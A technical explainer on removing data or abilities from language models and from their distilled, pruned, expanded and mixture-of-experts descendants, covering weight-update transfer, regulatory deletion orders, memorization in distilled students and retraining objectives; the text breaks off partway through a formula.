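# Unlearning in distilled, restructured, upcycled and pruned descendants of a language model

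## Why a weight update made for one model does not fit another

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data, or of a chosen ability, from a trained model. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each document affects many of these weights, so a developer cannot delete it like a file. Unlearning methods instead change the weights, usually for one model at a time.

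Suppose a developer's language model has learned one publisher's books. The publisher demands their removal, and the developer alters the weights until the model no longer continues passages from the books word for word. By then, three other models that the developer made from the first are in use, and all three may still reproduce the books. One is a small model for phones, made by distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Another is a pruned version, from which the developer cut a large share of the weights to save memory. The third is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several parallel blocks (the experts) and a router that decides which experts process each token (a word or piece of a word). The developer made it by upcycling, which means copying the feed-forward blocks of an ordinary "dense" model into several experts and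 training further.

The first model is called the base model, and any model made from its weights or outputs is a descendant. The forget set contains the publisher's passages, as examples of what the developer must remove. The retain set contains examples of what the model must still handle well, such as ordinary prose and other publishers' books.

### The unlearning update

Write θ for the base's weights before the removal and θ′ for its weights afterwards. The unlearning update is the difference between them, with one number for every weight:

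δ = θ′ − θ

If a descendant has weights φ, the cheapest conceivable correction is to add the same change to it:

φ′ = φ + s·δ

Here s is a scale that the developer tunes. Adding or subtracting weight differences this way is called weight arithmetic, and it needs no further training of the descendant.

The idea comes from work on task vectors. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a task vector as the element-wise difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Adding the vector gives a model the skill, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the subtraction to books. It fine-tunes a model on the text to be forgotten, which gives weights θ_ft, and then subtracts the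 task vector from the original weights: θ′ = θ − (θ_ft − θ). The unlearning update δ is therefore the task vector with its sign reversed. The paper's full method also trains on deliberately mismatched passages and changes only the weights with the largest gradients, to preserve the model's general abilities.

There is a good reason to expect the addition to work on a fine-tuned copy, that is, on the base after some further training, say on customer-service dialogues. The copy has the same architecture, so every number in δ has a weight to go to. Light fine-tuning also shifts the weights without rearranging them. Take a single layer whose matrix is W in the base and W + τ in the copy. For an input x to that layer, the corrected copy computes

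(W + τ + sδ)x = (W + τ)x + sδx

With s = 1, the update adds the same term δx in the copy as in the base, provided that the layer receives roughly the same x for the same text. Fine-tuning changes x somewhat, and the error can grow from layer to layer, so the developer has to try several values of s and test the results. The whole argument depends on weight correspondence, a known match between the descendant's individual weights and the base's.

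Correspondence is necessary but does not guarantee success. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell odd digits from even ones, using some data in which colour gave away the answer. They took a copy fine-tuned on one task and added λ times the vector from a second task, with λ ranging from −1 to 2. When the tasks were unrelated, λ = −0.6 left accuracy on the second task at chance level (50.34%) and accuracy on the first at 95.02%. When colour meant the same thing in both tasks, none of the subtractions widened the gap between the two accuracies, so the best λ for unlearning was 0, and accuracy on the second task stayed at 90.51%. Their mathematical guarantee for unlearning covers only unrelated and contradictory tasks in a one-layer Transformer. A publisher's novels share grammar and vocabulary with all the other novels the model should still handle, so unlearning them is close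 to the case where subtraction failed.

### Two ways the addition fails

The simpler problem is that the matrices may differ in shape. If a layer of the base has a 4096×4096 matrix, its part of δ has about 16.8 million entries. The matching layer of a student may have a 2048×2048 matrix, with about 4.2 million entries, so the two cannot be added. Cutting δ down to its first 2048 rows and columns would make the addition possible, but the first row of the student's matrix has no set relation to the first row of the base's. For a pruned model, the matching part of δ can be identified if the model's maker kept a list of the surviving rows and columns. Even then, that part of the update was computed for a network that still had the deleted units.

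The other failure leaves no such warning, because the shapes agree. A network of two units is enough to show it.

The first input, x₁, is 1 for a passage from the publisher's books and 0 otherwise. The second input, x₂, is 1 for an ordinary sentence and 0 otherwise. Unit A receives x₁ and unit B receives x₂. Each unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a score for the correct next word, calculated by multiplying each unit's value by an output weight of 1 and adding the results. The base stores its units in the order A, B, so its output weights are (1, 1). To make the base forget the books, the developer sets unit A's output weight to 0. The update is therefore δ = (−1, 0), which changes the base's output weights to (0, 1).

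A descendant could have the same two units in the order B, A. Its output weights would also be (1, 1), and it would give the same score as the base on every input. Adding δ would change its output weights to (0, 1). Because unit B comes first here, the update would remove unit B's contribution to the score.

| Model | Score on a publisher's passage | Score on an ordinary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base before unlearning | 1 | 1 |
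| Base after adding δ | 0 | 1 |
| Descendant before the update | 1 | 1 |
| Descendant after adding δ | 1 | 0 |

The descendant still handles the books perfectly but can no longer handle ordinary language. Comparing the two models' outputs beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the outputs were identical.

Anyone who knows how the units were reordered can fix this by rearranging the update to (0, −1). For a hidden layer of any size, let W₁ be the incoming weight matrix, W₂ the outgoing weight matrix, and P the permutation matrix that reorders the units. The reordered network has the matrices PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ and computes the same function. Its matching updates are Pδ₁ and δ₂Pᵀ, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the base model's updates to W₁ and W₂. Finding P by trying every order is practical only for very small layers. Two units have 2 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, while a layer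 of a language model has thousands of units.

The scale of the weights can differ as well as the order of the units. In the same small network, doubling the weight into unit A and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. But the original δ, even when applied in the right place, now changes the outgoing weight from 0.5 to −0.5, so the score on a publisher's passage falls to −1 instead of 0.

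Both variants are mild because the descendant still has a unit that performs the same function as A. A student trained from random weights may instead spread that function over many units that also do other things, in which case no reordering or rescaling of δ will make it fit. Matching shapes are therefore poor evidence that the weights correspond, and a record of how the descendant got its weights from the base is much better.

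### What counts as removal

Exact unlearning produces a result distributed as if the model had never used the data. The definition is based on distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples. If A(D) is the result of training on data D, and U is a procedure for removing the forget set F, then U is exact when U(A(D)) has the same distribution as A(D without F). Retraining from scratch meets this definition, as does partition-and-retrain, in which the developer splits the data among separately trained parts before the original training and later retrains only the part that used the deleted record. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, call exact unlearning the gold standard but consider it to require too much computation for modern deep networks.

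Approximate unlearning edits the finished weights and aims only to make the model behave similarly to an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the forget data. The oracle is the natural standard for judging the result, but few can afford to train one for a large language model, and Dou and colleagues describe such retraining as impractical.

The distinction between exact and approximate unlearning matters for descendants in two ways. First, exact deletion in the base does not change a student that learned from the base's earlier outputs. Exact unlearning for that student means matching a student whose teacher never used the forget set. Second, weight arithmetic gives an approximate result even if θ′ comes from full retraining, because a copy fine-tuned from θ′ would have taken its own path through training, and φ + sδ only estimates where that path would have ended.

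It also matters whether a request is to remove particular records, as the publisher's is, or a capability such as helping with weapons, whichever documents it came from. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two and address only what they call concept-level requests, where the forget set is a sample of some class, topic or behaviour. Their method records the activations (the internal signals at each layer) for the forget and retain sets and finds the few directions that dominate each. It then subtracts the part of the fine-tuning change that lies along the forget directions, with a penalty for disturbing the retain directions. This works when the directions for the unwanted material are largely distinct from those for other material. A random handful of training records has no such distinct directions, and Tang and colleagues say their method cannot subtract such a set, though it can flag the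 problem before any edit. Their main experiments are on image classifiers, and their trial on a 3-billion-parameter language model is preliminary.

A model can lose specific training records without losing the related capability, or the reverse. An oracle model that never used one chemistry textbook will still have learned chemistry from the rest of its data. A model that fails every chemistry question could in principle still complete a page of the textbook word for word. The two kinds of removal therefore need different tests. To test for memorized text, Dou and colleagues cut each book into stretches of 200 tokens, gave the model the first 100, and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the next 100. A publisher wants low overlap, but this does not show whether the model still knows the plot. Their models had also learned the ten books during one recent round of fine-tuning,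 which is probably easier to reverse than learning from the original training. Much of the evidence on descendants concerns capabilities, so it is at best indirect evidence for a publisher's request.

### Legal reasons for correcting descendants

The regulatory texts most relevant to models made from tainted data concern personal data. They apply to the publisher's case only by analogy, unless the books contain information about identifiable living people.

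The main European text is Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. It considers models that a company developed by processing personal data unlawfully. National authorities may order the company to erase part of the training data. If that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided that this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider remedies such as retraining. A second company that acquires and deploys the model must ensure that its own processing is lawful. Authorities should examine whether it checked the source of the data and any earlier finding of infringement by a regulator or court. The original developer may have to notify it of an erasure. If the model can be shown, not merely claimed, to be anonymous in operation, its unlawful development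 should not affect its later use.

The Opinion's three scenarios each follow one model from development to deployment, and none covers a second model distilled from the first. On a natural reading, a student that can still output a person's data is in the same position as its teacher, while one that provably cannot is outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The student's legal status would then depend entirely on testing it. The standard for anonymity is also changing. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that draft EDPB guidelines of July 2026, open for comment until 30 October, treat the same information as personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A student might therefore count as personal data for the developer who holds the training set and as anonymous for a customer who does not, although nobody has settled whether this approach applies to model weights.

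It is also unclear whether approximate unlearning amounts to erasure. The Opinion mentions unlearning among measures that can reduce the risk to individuals, which is a more modest role than erasure. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. According to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB accepts in that draft that nobody can really delete personal data from a trained model with present techniques.

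American orders are blunter in requiring companies to delete models. The law journal Jotwell dates this remedy to 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that originated even partly from the data it had collected. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo-app company Everalbum also covered models, giving the company 90 days to destroy any "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days to delete its facial-recognition photos and all models "derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid also had to identify the non-government third parties that had received such material, instruct them to delete it and demand written confirmation.

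A distilled student fits the words "derived in part" because its teacher learned from the photos. The deletion clause sets no minimum level of influence and makes no exception for a model after unlearning. Taken literally, it still covers an approximately unlearned base, because that model's weights began as the old ones. Only a model retrained without the data would no longer be derived from it. Both documents are settlements, so neither came with a contested ruling on this point.

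In the newest case, deletion extended to a third party that had received the data. The dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group settled with the FTC in March 2026 over photos that had gone to the facial-recognition company Clarifai. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes an order against misrepresenting how the companies handle data. Clarifai, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted about three million photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos and the facial-recognition models behind them*.

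### Routes to a corrected descendant

When the weights of the base and the descendant don't correspond, a developer has three options. The first is to rerun an unlearning method on each descendant, using the forget and retain sets but not δ. The second is to rebuild, which means discarding the old descendant and distilling a new one from the unlearned base. The third is to transfer the change through representations. The developer runs the same texts through both models, fits a map between their hidden states (the vectors that each layer produces), and uses that map to convert the change in the base into a corresponding change in the descendant.

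## What each kind of descendant keeps of its base

How much work a descendant needs depends on which of its weights still correspond to the base's and whether it contains the unwanted material at all. Where weights correspond, part of the update δ may still be usable. If the material never reached the descendant, the developer only has to confirm its absence with tests. Neither fact can be inferred from the other. A pruned model can come with a complete record of its surviving weights but no longer contain the publisher's books, while a student that shares no weights with the base may still continue some passages word for word.

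### How developers make each kind

Distillation comes in a soft and a hard form. In soft distillation, the developer runs text through the teacher and records the probability that it gives to every possible next token. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's p_T:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

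The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. In hard distillation, the teacher generates texts and the student trains on them as it would on ordinary documents. Neither form of distillation copies weights, so δ is useless for a student that started from random weights.

Pruning, by contrast, starts from the base's own weights. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, distinguish two types. Unstructured pruning multiplies the weights by a mask M of the same size, which has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. A common rule removes the weights closest to zero. The matrices keep their shape and each surviving weight keeps its position, so the developer can mask the update in the same way:

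φ′ = φ + s·(M ⊙ δ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In the following 3×3 example, pruning removes the three smallest weights and s is 1.

| Row | Base weights W | Update δ | Mask M | Pruned weights after the masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.7, 0, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.7, −0.6 | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.7, −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.05, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |

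The weight in the bottom-left corner was only −0.05, so pruning removed it. Its update was 0.4, the largest in δ, and the mask discards that too. For the input (1, 0, 0), the full update would change the layer's output by (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4), but the masked update changes it by (−0.2, 0, 0). A small weight can have a large update, so a masked δ may lose much of its effect. Adding δ without the mask would fill the pruned positions and undo the compression.

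If nobody has trained the model since pruning it, the developer can get the same result more simply by applying the old mask to the unlearned base, because M ⊙ W + M ⊙ δ equals M ⊙ (W + δ). However, the deleted data may have influenced the mask as well. The masked update is only useful when the pruned model has since learned something that the developer wants to keep.

Structured pruning removes whole units, attention heads or layers, so the matrices shrink. Suppose the developer keeps rows 1 and 3 and columns 2 and 3 of the same W. The remaining matrix has the rows (−0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8). The same selection from δ has the rows (0.3, 0) and (−0.1, −0.3), and adding it to the remaining matrix gives (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.5). The top-left corner of δ, with the rows (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0), has the same shape but would change every weight by an amount intended for a different weight. In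 general, the indexed update is RδCᵀ, where R and C are the matrices that select the surviving rows and columns.

Developers usually train a pruned model further to repair the damage from pruning. After a short repair, the list of surviving units should still be a good guide to what each weight does. With longer training, the surviving units take on functions of the removed ones, so the list still records where each weight came from but becomes a poor guide to its function.

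Depth expansion inserts new layers into a model. Each Transformer layer adds its output f(h) to a running vector h. If the developer sets the output weights of the inserted layers to zero, f(h) is 0 for those layers and the expanded model initially computes exactly what the base did. Each original layer can receive its own part of δ. But δ has no part for the inserted layers, which may have learned some of the unwanted material during later training.

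Attention conversion replaces the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another with a more efficient design. The feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights in a typical layer, can stay as they are. Updates to the base's attention weights can sometimes be carried over to the converted part too. In one common conversion, the developer replaces several key matrices K₁, …, K_g with their average. If the updates to those matrices are δ₁, …, δ_g, the matching update is the average of the δs, because averaging the updated matrices gives the same result as adding the average update to the averaged matrix. There is generally no such rule for conversions to quite different components, such as recurrent layers.

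An upcycled model keeps the base's attention weights. A developer could also copy the unlearning update for each feed-forward block into every expert made from that block, though further training makes the experts diverge from the block and from one another. The router has no counterpart in the base.

The phrase "no shared weights" is therefore strictly true only of students that started from random weights or an unrelated model. Every other kind of descendant keeps at least some weights that can be traced to the base.

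### Models with two parents

Many published models combine these methods, and some take their weights from one model and are trained on the outputs of another. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by structured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, using output probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. An update computed for the 70B model cannot be applied to these smaller models, because the 70B model contributed only outputs. Applying an update computed for the 8B model would require the list of units that survived pruning, which does not come with the released weights. Even that list would probably be of little use after so much training.

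In DeepSeek's R1 distilled models, the parent that supplied the weights is more clearly separate from the parent that supplied the training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model R1. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teacher has 671 billion parameters and the smallest student 1.5 billion. If the unwanted material was in the original Qwen model, the student is an ordinary fine-tuned copy of that model and the developer can try adding δ. If the material was in R1, its weights don't correspond to the student's, even though R1 supplied much of what the student learned. The student's category therefore depends on which parent the deletion concerns.

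Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has one parent, the dense model Qwen-1.8B. Alibaba split the base's feed-forward blocks into smaller experts instead of copying them whole, and added some randomness at initialization because it made training converge faster. Even before further training, the experts were not exact copies of anything in the base.

Developers do not always have good records of such histories, but they can sometimes recover a parent from the weights. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, start from a candidate parent with weights θ_p and a child with weights θ_c. They estimate what the child would output if it were a fine-tuned version of that parent:

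f̄(x) = f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x)·(θ_c − θ_p)

Here f_p(x) is the parent's output and the gradient ∇f_p(x) describes how that output responds to small changes in the weights. The estimate should be close to the child's actual output for the true parent but poor for an unrelated model, because the difference in weights then has nothing to do with the gradient. The two sets of weights can be subtracted only if both models have the same shape.

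Yu and Wang also trained a detector on known pairs of parent and child models. In a demonstration with 300 networks, it correctly identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. They then assembled an image model from layers of several others and fine-tuned it, and the detector traced each layer to its source. Tracing layers in a similar way would be useful for depth-expanded and converted language models. But Yu and Wang worked with vision models, and the child models came from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights much less than training on trillions of tokens after pruning.

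### Correcting a family of models by position

Where descendants still correspond to their base, many models can be corrected at once. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing a graph with an arrow from each model to those that inherit from it, then searching for the earliest models that learned the unwanted data. Every model downstream of these needs correction.

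To find the weights to change, they use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions on some data depend on each weight. For weight number l, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability:

F_l = E[(∂ log p / ∂w_l)²]

The method calculates one score, F̂_l, from the forget data in the ancestor, and another, F_l, from the descendant's training data in the descendant itself. If F̂_l / F_l exceeds a threshold γ, the weight matters unusually much for the forget data, and the method shrinks it:

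w_l ← min(τ·F_l / F̂_l, η) · w_l

The developer tunes γ, τ and η. For example, if τ = η = 1 and γ is below 4, a weight of 0.8 shrinks to 0.2 when its forget score is four times its ordinary score. If a descendant has several tainted ancestors, the method uses the highest of their scores for each weight.

This approach compares the score of weight l in the ancestor with the score of weight l in the descendant, so it relies on the same correspondence even though it does not add the base's δ. A model can be corrected before its parent is. Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing whole classes of images from image classifiers. After they removed one class, accuracy on that class was 0% in every setting, and average accuracy on the other classes was 94.53% on the CIFAR-100 dataset and 79.49% on TinyImageNet. In one TinyImageNet test with the DenseNet161 network, retraining a chain of three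 models took about 3,000 seconds, and the new method took about 5. The last model in the chain had an accuracy of 76.02% on the other classes, compared with 98.80% after retraining. When Liu and colleagues removed ten classes from models that had learned new classes step by step, accuracy on the remaining classes fell as low as 45.46%.

These results only weakly support using the method on language models with altered architectures. Liu and colleagues list distillation as one way models inherit from each other, but within each family they tested, all the models share one architecture. Their method also changes only the last layer, where an image classifier has a separate row of weights for each class. Shrinking a row stops the classifier from choosing that class, even if earlier layers still encode information about it. A language model's last layer has a row for each token in its vocabulary,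 so there is no row to shrink for a particular book.

### Memorized text in distilled students

For a student without corresponding weights, it is more useful to ask whether it learned the content of the books. The most detailed evidence comes from Borkar and colleagues, who trained three models on the same million web texts from FineWeb, each 256 tokens long. The teacher was Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the texts in the usual way. The student, the much smaller Pythia 1.4B, learned from the teacher's probabilities on those texts by soft distillation. The baseline was a second copy of Pythia 1.4B, trained directly on the texts with about as much computation as the student.

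In the memorization test, each model received the first 50 tokens of a text and continued it by choosing the most likely token at each step. A text counted as memorized if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The rates were 0.33% for the teacher, 0.17% for the baseline and 0.07% for the student. The baseline memorized about 2.4 times as much as the student, although the student predicted new text slightly better. The order was the same in two other model families. In one of them, OLMo-2, the rates were 8.90% for the teacher, 0.40% for the baseline and 0.09% for the student.

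Borkar and colleagues count a text as inherited if the teacher and student both memorized it but the baseline did not. The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the student inherited 18 of them, or about 0.9%. They attribute the low figure to the training objective. Ordinary training pushes a small model toward confident predictions of the exact next token, even in texts that are too complex for it. Soft distillation penalizes the student less for uncertain predictions when it cannot match the teacher's confidence.

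The 0.9% figure understates the share of memorized passages that survive distillation, because it excludes texts that a small model would have memorized anyway, and a publisher wants those gone too. The student memorized 706 texts in total, of which the teacher and the baseline had both also memorized 676. Adding the 18 inherited texts gives 694 of the teacher's roughly 3,300 memorized texts, or about 21%. Most were highly compressible, which typically means repetitive or formulaic. Ordinary pages from a novel are less compressible.

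In another experiment in the same study, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts from the distillation data and trained a new student with a teacher that had learned them. The new student memorized only four texts, none of them among the 706. Verbatim memorization in this set-up therefore depended heavily on whether the student itself had seen the text. A student whose distillation data contained no passages from the books is less likely to reproduce them, although a filter can miss some of the many copies and quotations of popular books online.

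It may be possible to find the riskiest texts before distillation. A simple classifier that used compressibility and the teacher's uncertainty about each text found every memorized example in the test set, with a precision of 99.4%. But the test set had only three non-memorized examples for each memorized one. At the same error rate, the classifier would flag about 2,700 of the million texts to catch the 706 memorized texts, and 2,700 is still few enough to delete.

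*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) appears to contradict this study. Dankers and Raunak trained large translation models as teachers on between 12 and 48 million sentence pairs. They trained smaller student models on the same source sentences paired with the teachers' translations, and baselines of the students' size on the original translations. The students produced exact copies of the original translations 3.4% more often than the baselines did. They also showed 57% more extractive memorization, which means producing the full translation after receiving at most 75% of the source sentence. The teachers still memorized more than the students.

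Hard distillation accounts for part of the difference. When the teacher repeats a training text exactly, that text becomes a training target for the student. Borkar and colleagues also tested hard distillation, and the student inherited 50 of the 1,955 texts (about 2.6%) instead of 18. But its overall memorization rate was still 0.07%, well below the baseline's, so training on generated text cannot explain the whole reversal.

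The amount of original text that passes through the teacher is probably more important. A source sentence leaves a translator few options, and the translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original targets. The Pythia teacher, continuing web pages from a 50-token opening, reproduced only 0.33% under the memorization test, so the translation students received a much larger share of the original corpus through their teachers. An exact match in translation does not necessarily indicate memorization, however, since a better translator will match the reference more often without having memorized it. The students were better translators than the baselines, which may explain some of the 3.4%. The 57% is harder to explain this way, because translation skill alone is not enough to produce text that corresponds to a missing part of the source.

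Students can also memorize things that their teachers did not. In one example from Dankers and Raunak, a student and its teacher were given only the beginning of a source sentence about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic, and only the student added the name of a website from the missing part. Of the students' extractively memorized examples, 59% came from the teachers' translations rather than the original corpus. Testing a student only on passages the base could reproduce would therefore miss some of what the student has memorized.

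In both of these studies, the students used the same inputs as their teachers. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) gave them different inputs. They split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on the other using six methods. The students still reproduced 11.35% of the examples their teachers had memorized. Extraction worked best for classification and for questions about a supplied text. Answers to these are often short or easy to find in the prompt, so some matches may not come from memory.

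Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer from a student whether a given example had been in its teacher's training data. One of their attacks scored between 0.64 and 0.83 depending on the distillation method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and open questions, where verbatim extraction was less successful. A student may therefore contain statistical evidence that its teacher was trained on a book, even if the student cannot reproduce the book's text.

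### Knowledge and traits that the student's data lack

Removing passages from the distillation data is a weaker safeguard against the transfer of general knowledge. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers. The teachers learned two domains with the same broad classes but different kinds of images. A student trained only on images from one of these domains acquired only the teacher's knowledge of that domain. Adding images from outside both domains to the training data also improved the student's performance on the domain it had never seen.

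Michel and colleagues suggest that the teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar images conveys general knowledge. Students lost part of the transferred knowledge when they later learned from other teachers. The classes were the same in both domains, which makes the task easier than learning an entirely new subject. The result is a reason to test a distilled language model's knowledge of a book's plot even when the distillation data contained no passage from the book.

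Subliminal learning is a more surprising kind of transfer. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model in its instructions that it loved cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and a simplified calculation shows why.

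Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the small change that gives the teacher its trait. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

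Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its slopes are then no longer J and the gap between the outputs no longer comes from Δ_T alone. The argument also covers only one small step, as *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out in its summary of the theory.

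Later experiments have shown that shared starting weights make the effect much stronger but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs were clear transfers, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia models that differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% of runs were clear transfers, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo architectures, 14% were, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

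Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable channel. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on to each weight matrix. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training with one system prompt, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. A negative test under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that nothing was transferred. Tang, Anand and Paulo obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues mainly used models of 4 and 7 billion, so LoRA is not essential in every model.

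Soft distillation transfers such traits more directly. Tang, Anand and Paulo screened the students' training text for the preferred animal, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured words connected with it, and the students acquired the preference. Excluding animal names from the training objective sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model. A developer who removes a publisher's characters from the text but trains on a tainted teacher's full probabilities may face a similar problem. However, all these experiments concern preferences and provide no direct evidence about passages or facts. If subliminal transfer matters for unlearning, the most exposed descendants are probably those pruned from the base and then distilled from it, since teacher and student have closely related weights.

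### Sorting the descendants

Distillation can filter out much of the text a model has memorized while passing on its general knowledge, so the two need separate checks. The table sorts the descendants on this basis. The entries on distilled students follow from the experiments above. For models that start from the base's own weights, the entries on content are presumptions, because these models begin with much of what the base knew and only testing can show what they have lost since.

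| Kind of descendant | Weights that still correspond to the base's | Memorized text | General knowledge and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student from random weights | None | Low risk if the passages were absent from its data; higher if the teacher generated its training text | Knowledge likely in part; subliminal traits weak |
| Student from another existing model | None with the teacher; most with the model it started from | As above, plus anything the starting model had memorized | Likely from both parents |
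| Unstructured pruned model | All positions that are not zero | Presumably present after light pruning, uncertain after heavy pruning | Presumably present, perhaps weakened |
| Structured pruned model, then distilled | Surviving rows and columns, less reliably after long training | Uncertain; depends on the pruning and the distillation data | Likely; related weights may help traits to transfer |
| Depth-expanded model | Original layers | Presumably present | Presumably present |
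| Model with converted attention | Feed-forward blocks, and sometimes averaged attention heads | Presumably present, perhaps weakened | Presumably present |
| Upcycled mixture-of-experts model | Attention weights, and the experts until training separates them | Presumably present, possibly in several experts | Presumably present |

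## Rerunning unlearning on distilled, resized and pruned models

The most direct way to correct a descendant is to set δ aside and unlearn again on the descendant itself. The procedure is the same for a small student, a pruned model or a model with extra layers:

1. Obtain the forget and retain sets as plain text and split them into tokens with the descendant's own tokenizer. Measure how much of the forget set the descendant can reproduce. A distilled student may have learned little of it, and further unlearning would then put its other abilities at risk for little benefit.
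2. Choose an unlearning objective, which is a formula that training tries to make as small as possible.
3. Try several settings on this descendant, such as different learning rates (the size of each training step).
4. Stop when the descendant does no better on the forget set than a model that never learned it, or when its other abilities have fallen as far as the developer will accept.
5. Test the result on passages and questions that played no part in the tuning.

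### Why an objective carries over when an update does not

The update δ is a list of changes to particular weights. An objective L depends only on what a model computes, such as the probability it gives to a passage. In each training step, the descendant's weights φ change by

φ ← φ − η·∇L(φ)

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇L(φ) contains the slope of L with respect to each of the descendant's own weights. The gradient therefore always has the right shape and applies to the right units.

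The two-unit network from earlier shows the difference. Suppose we train only the output weights, to lower the score L on a publisher's passage. Only unit A is active on such a passage, so the gradient of L is (1, 0) in the base and (0, 1) in the descendant, which has the two units in reverse order. With a learning rate of 1, one step changes the base's output weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and the descendant's from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Both models forget the passage and still handle ordinary sentences, even though the training procedure used no information about the reordering.

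The settings carry over less well. In the rescaled version of the network, the weight into unit A is 2 and the weight out of it is 0.5. The unit's value on the passage is now 2, so the slope is also 2. With a learning rate of 1, the output weight falls to −1.5 and the score to −3. A learning rate of 0.25 would bring the score to exactly 0. Two models that give identical answers can thus need learning rates that differ by a factor of four.

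### Three common objectives

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set:

L_GD(φ) = E_F[log p_φ(x)] − λ·E_R[log p_φ(x)]

Here p_φ(x) is the probability the descendant assigns to text x, E_F and E_R are averages over the forget and retain sets, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. Lowering L_GD makes the forget texts less likely and the retain texts more likely.

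The weakness of this objective is that log p has no lower limit. The slope of log p with respect to a token's raw score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when the token's probability p is 0.9 and almost 1 when the token is very unlikely. Training therefore keeps lowering the token's probability long after the model has stopped producing the text. Without a retain term, the method is called gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it ruined a model's general usefulness within tens of steps.

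Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. If r(x) = p_φ(x) / p_ref(x) is the ratio of their probabilities for a text, the objective is

L_NPO(φ) = (2/β)·E_F[log(1 + r(x)^β)]

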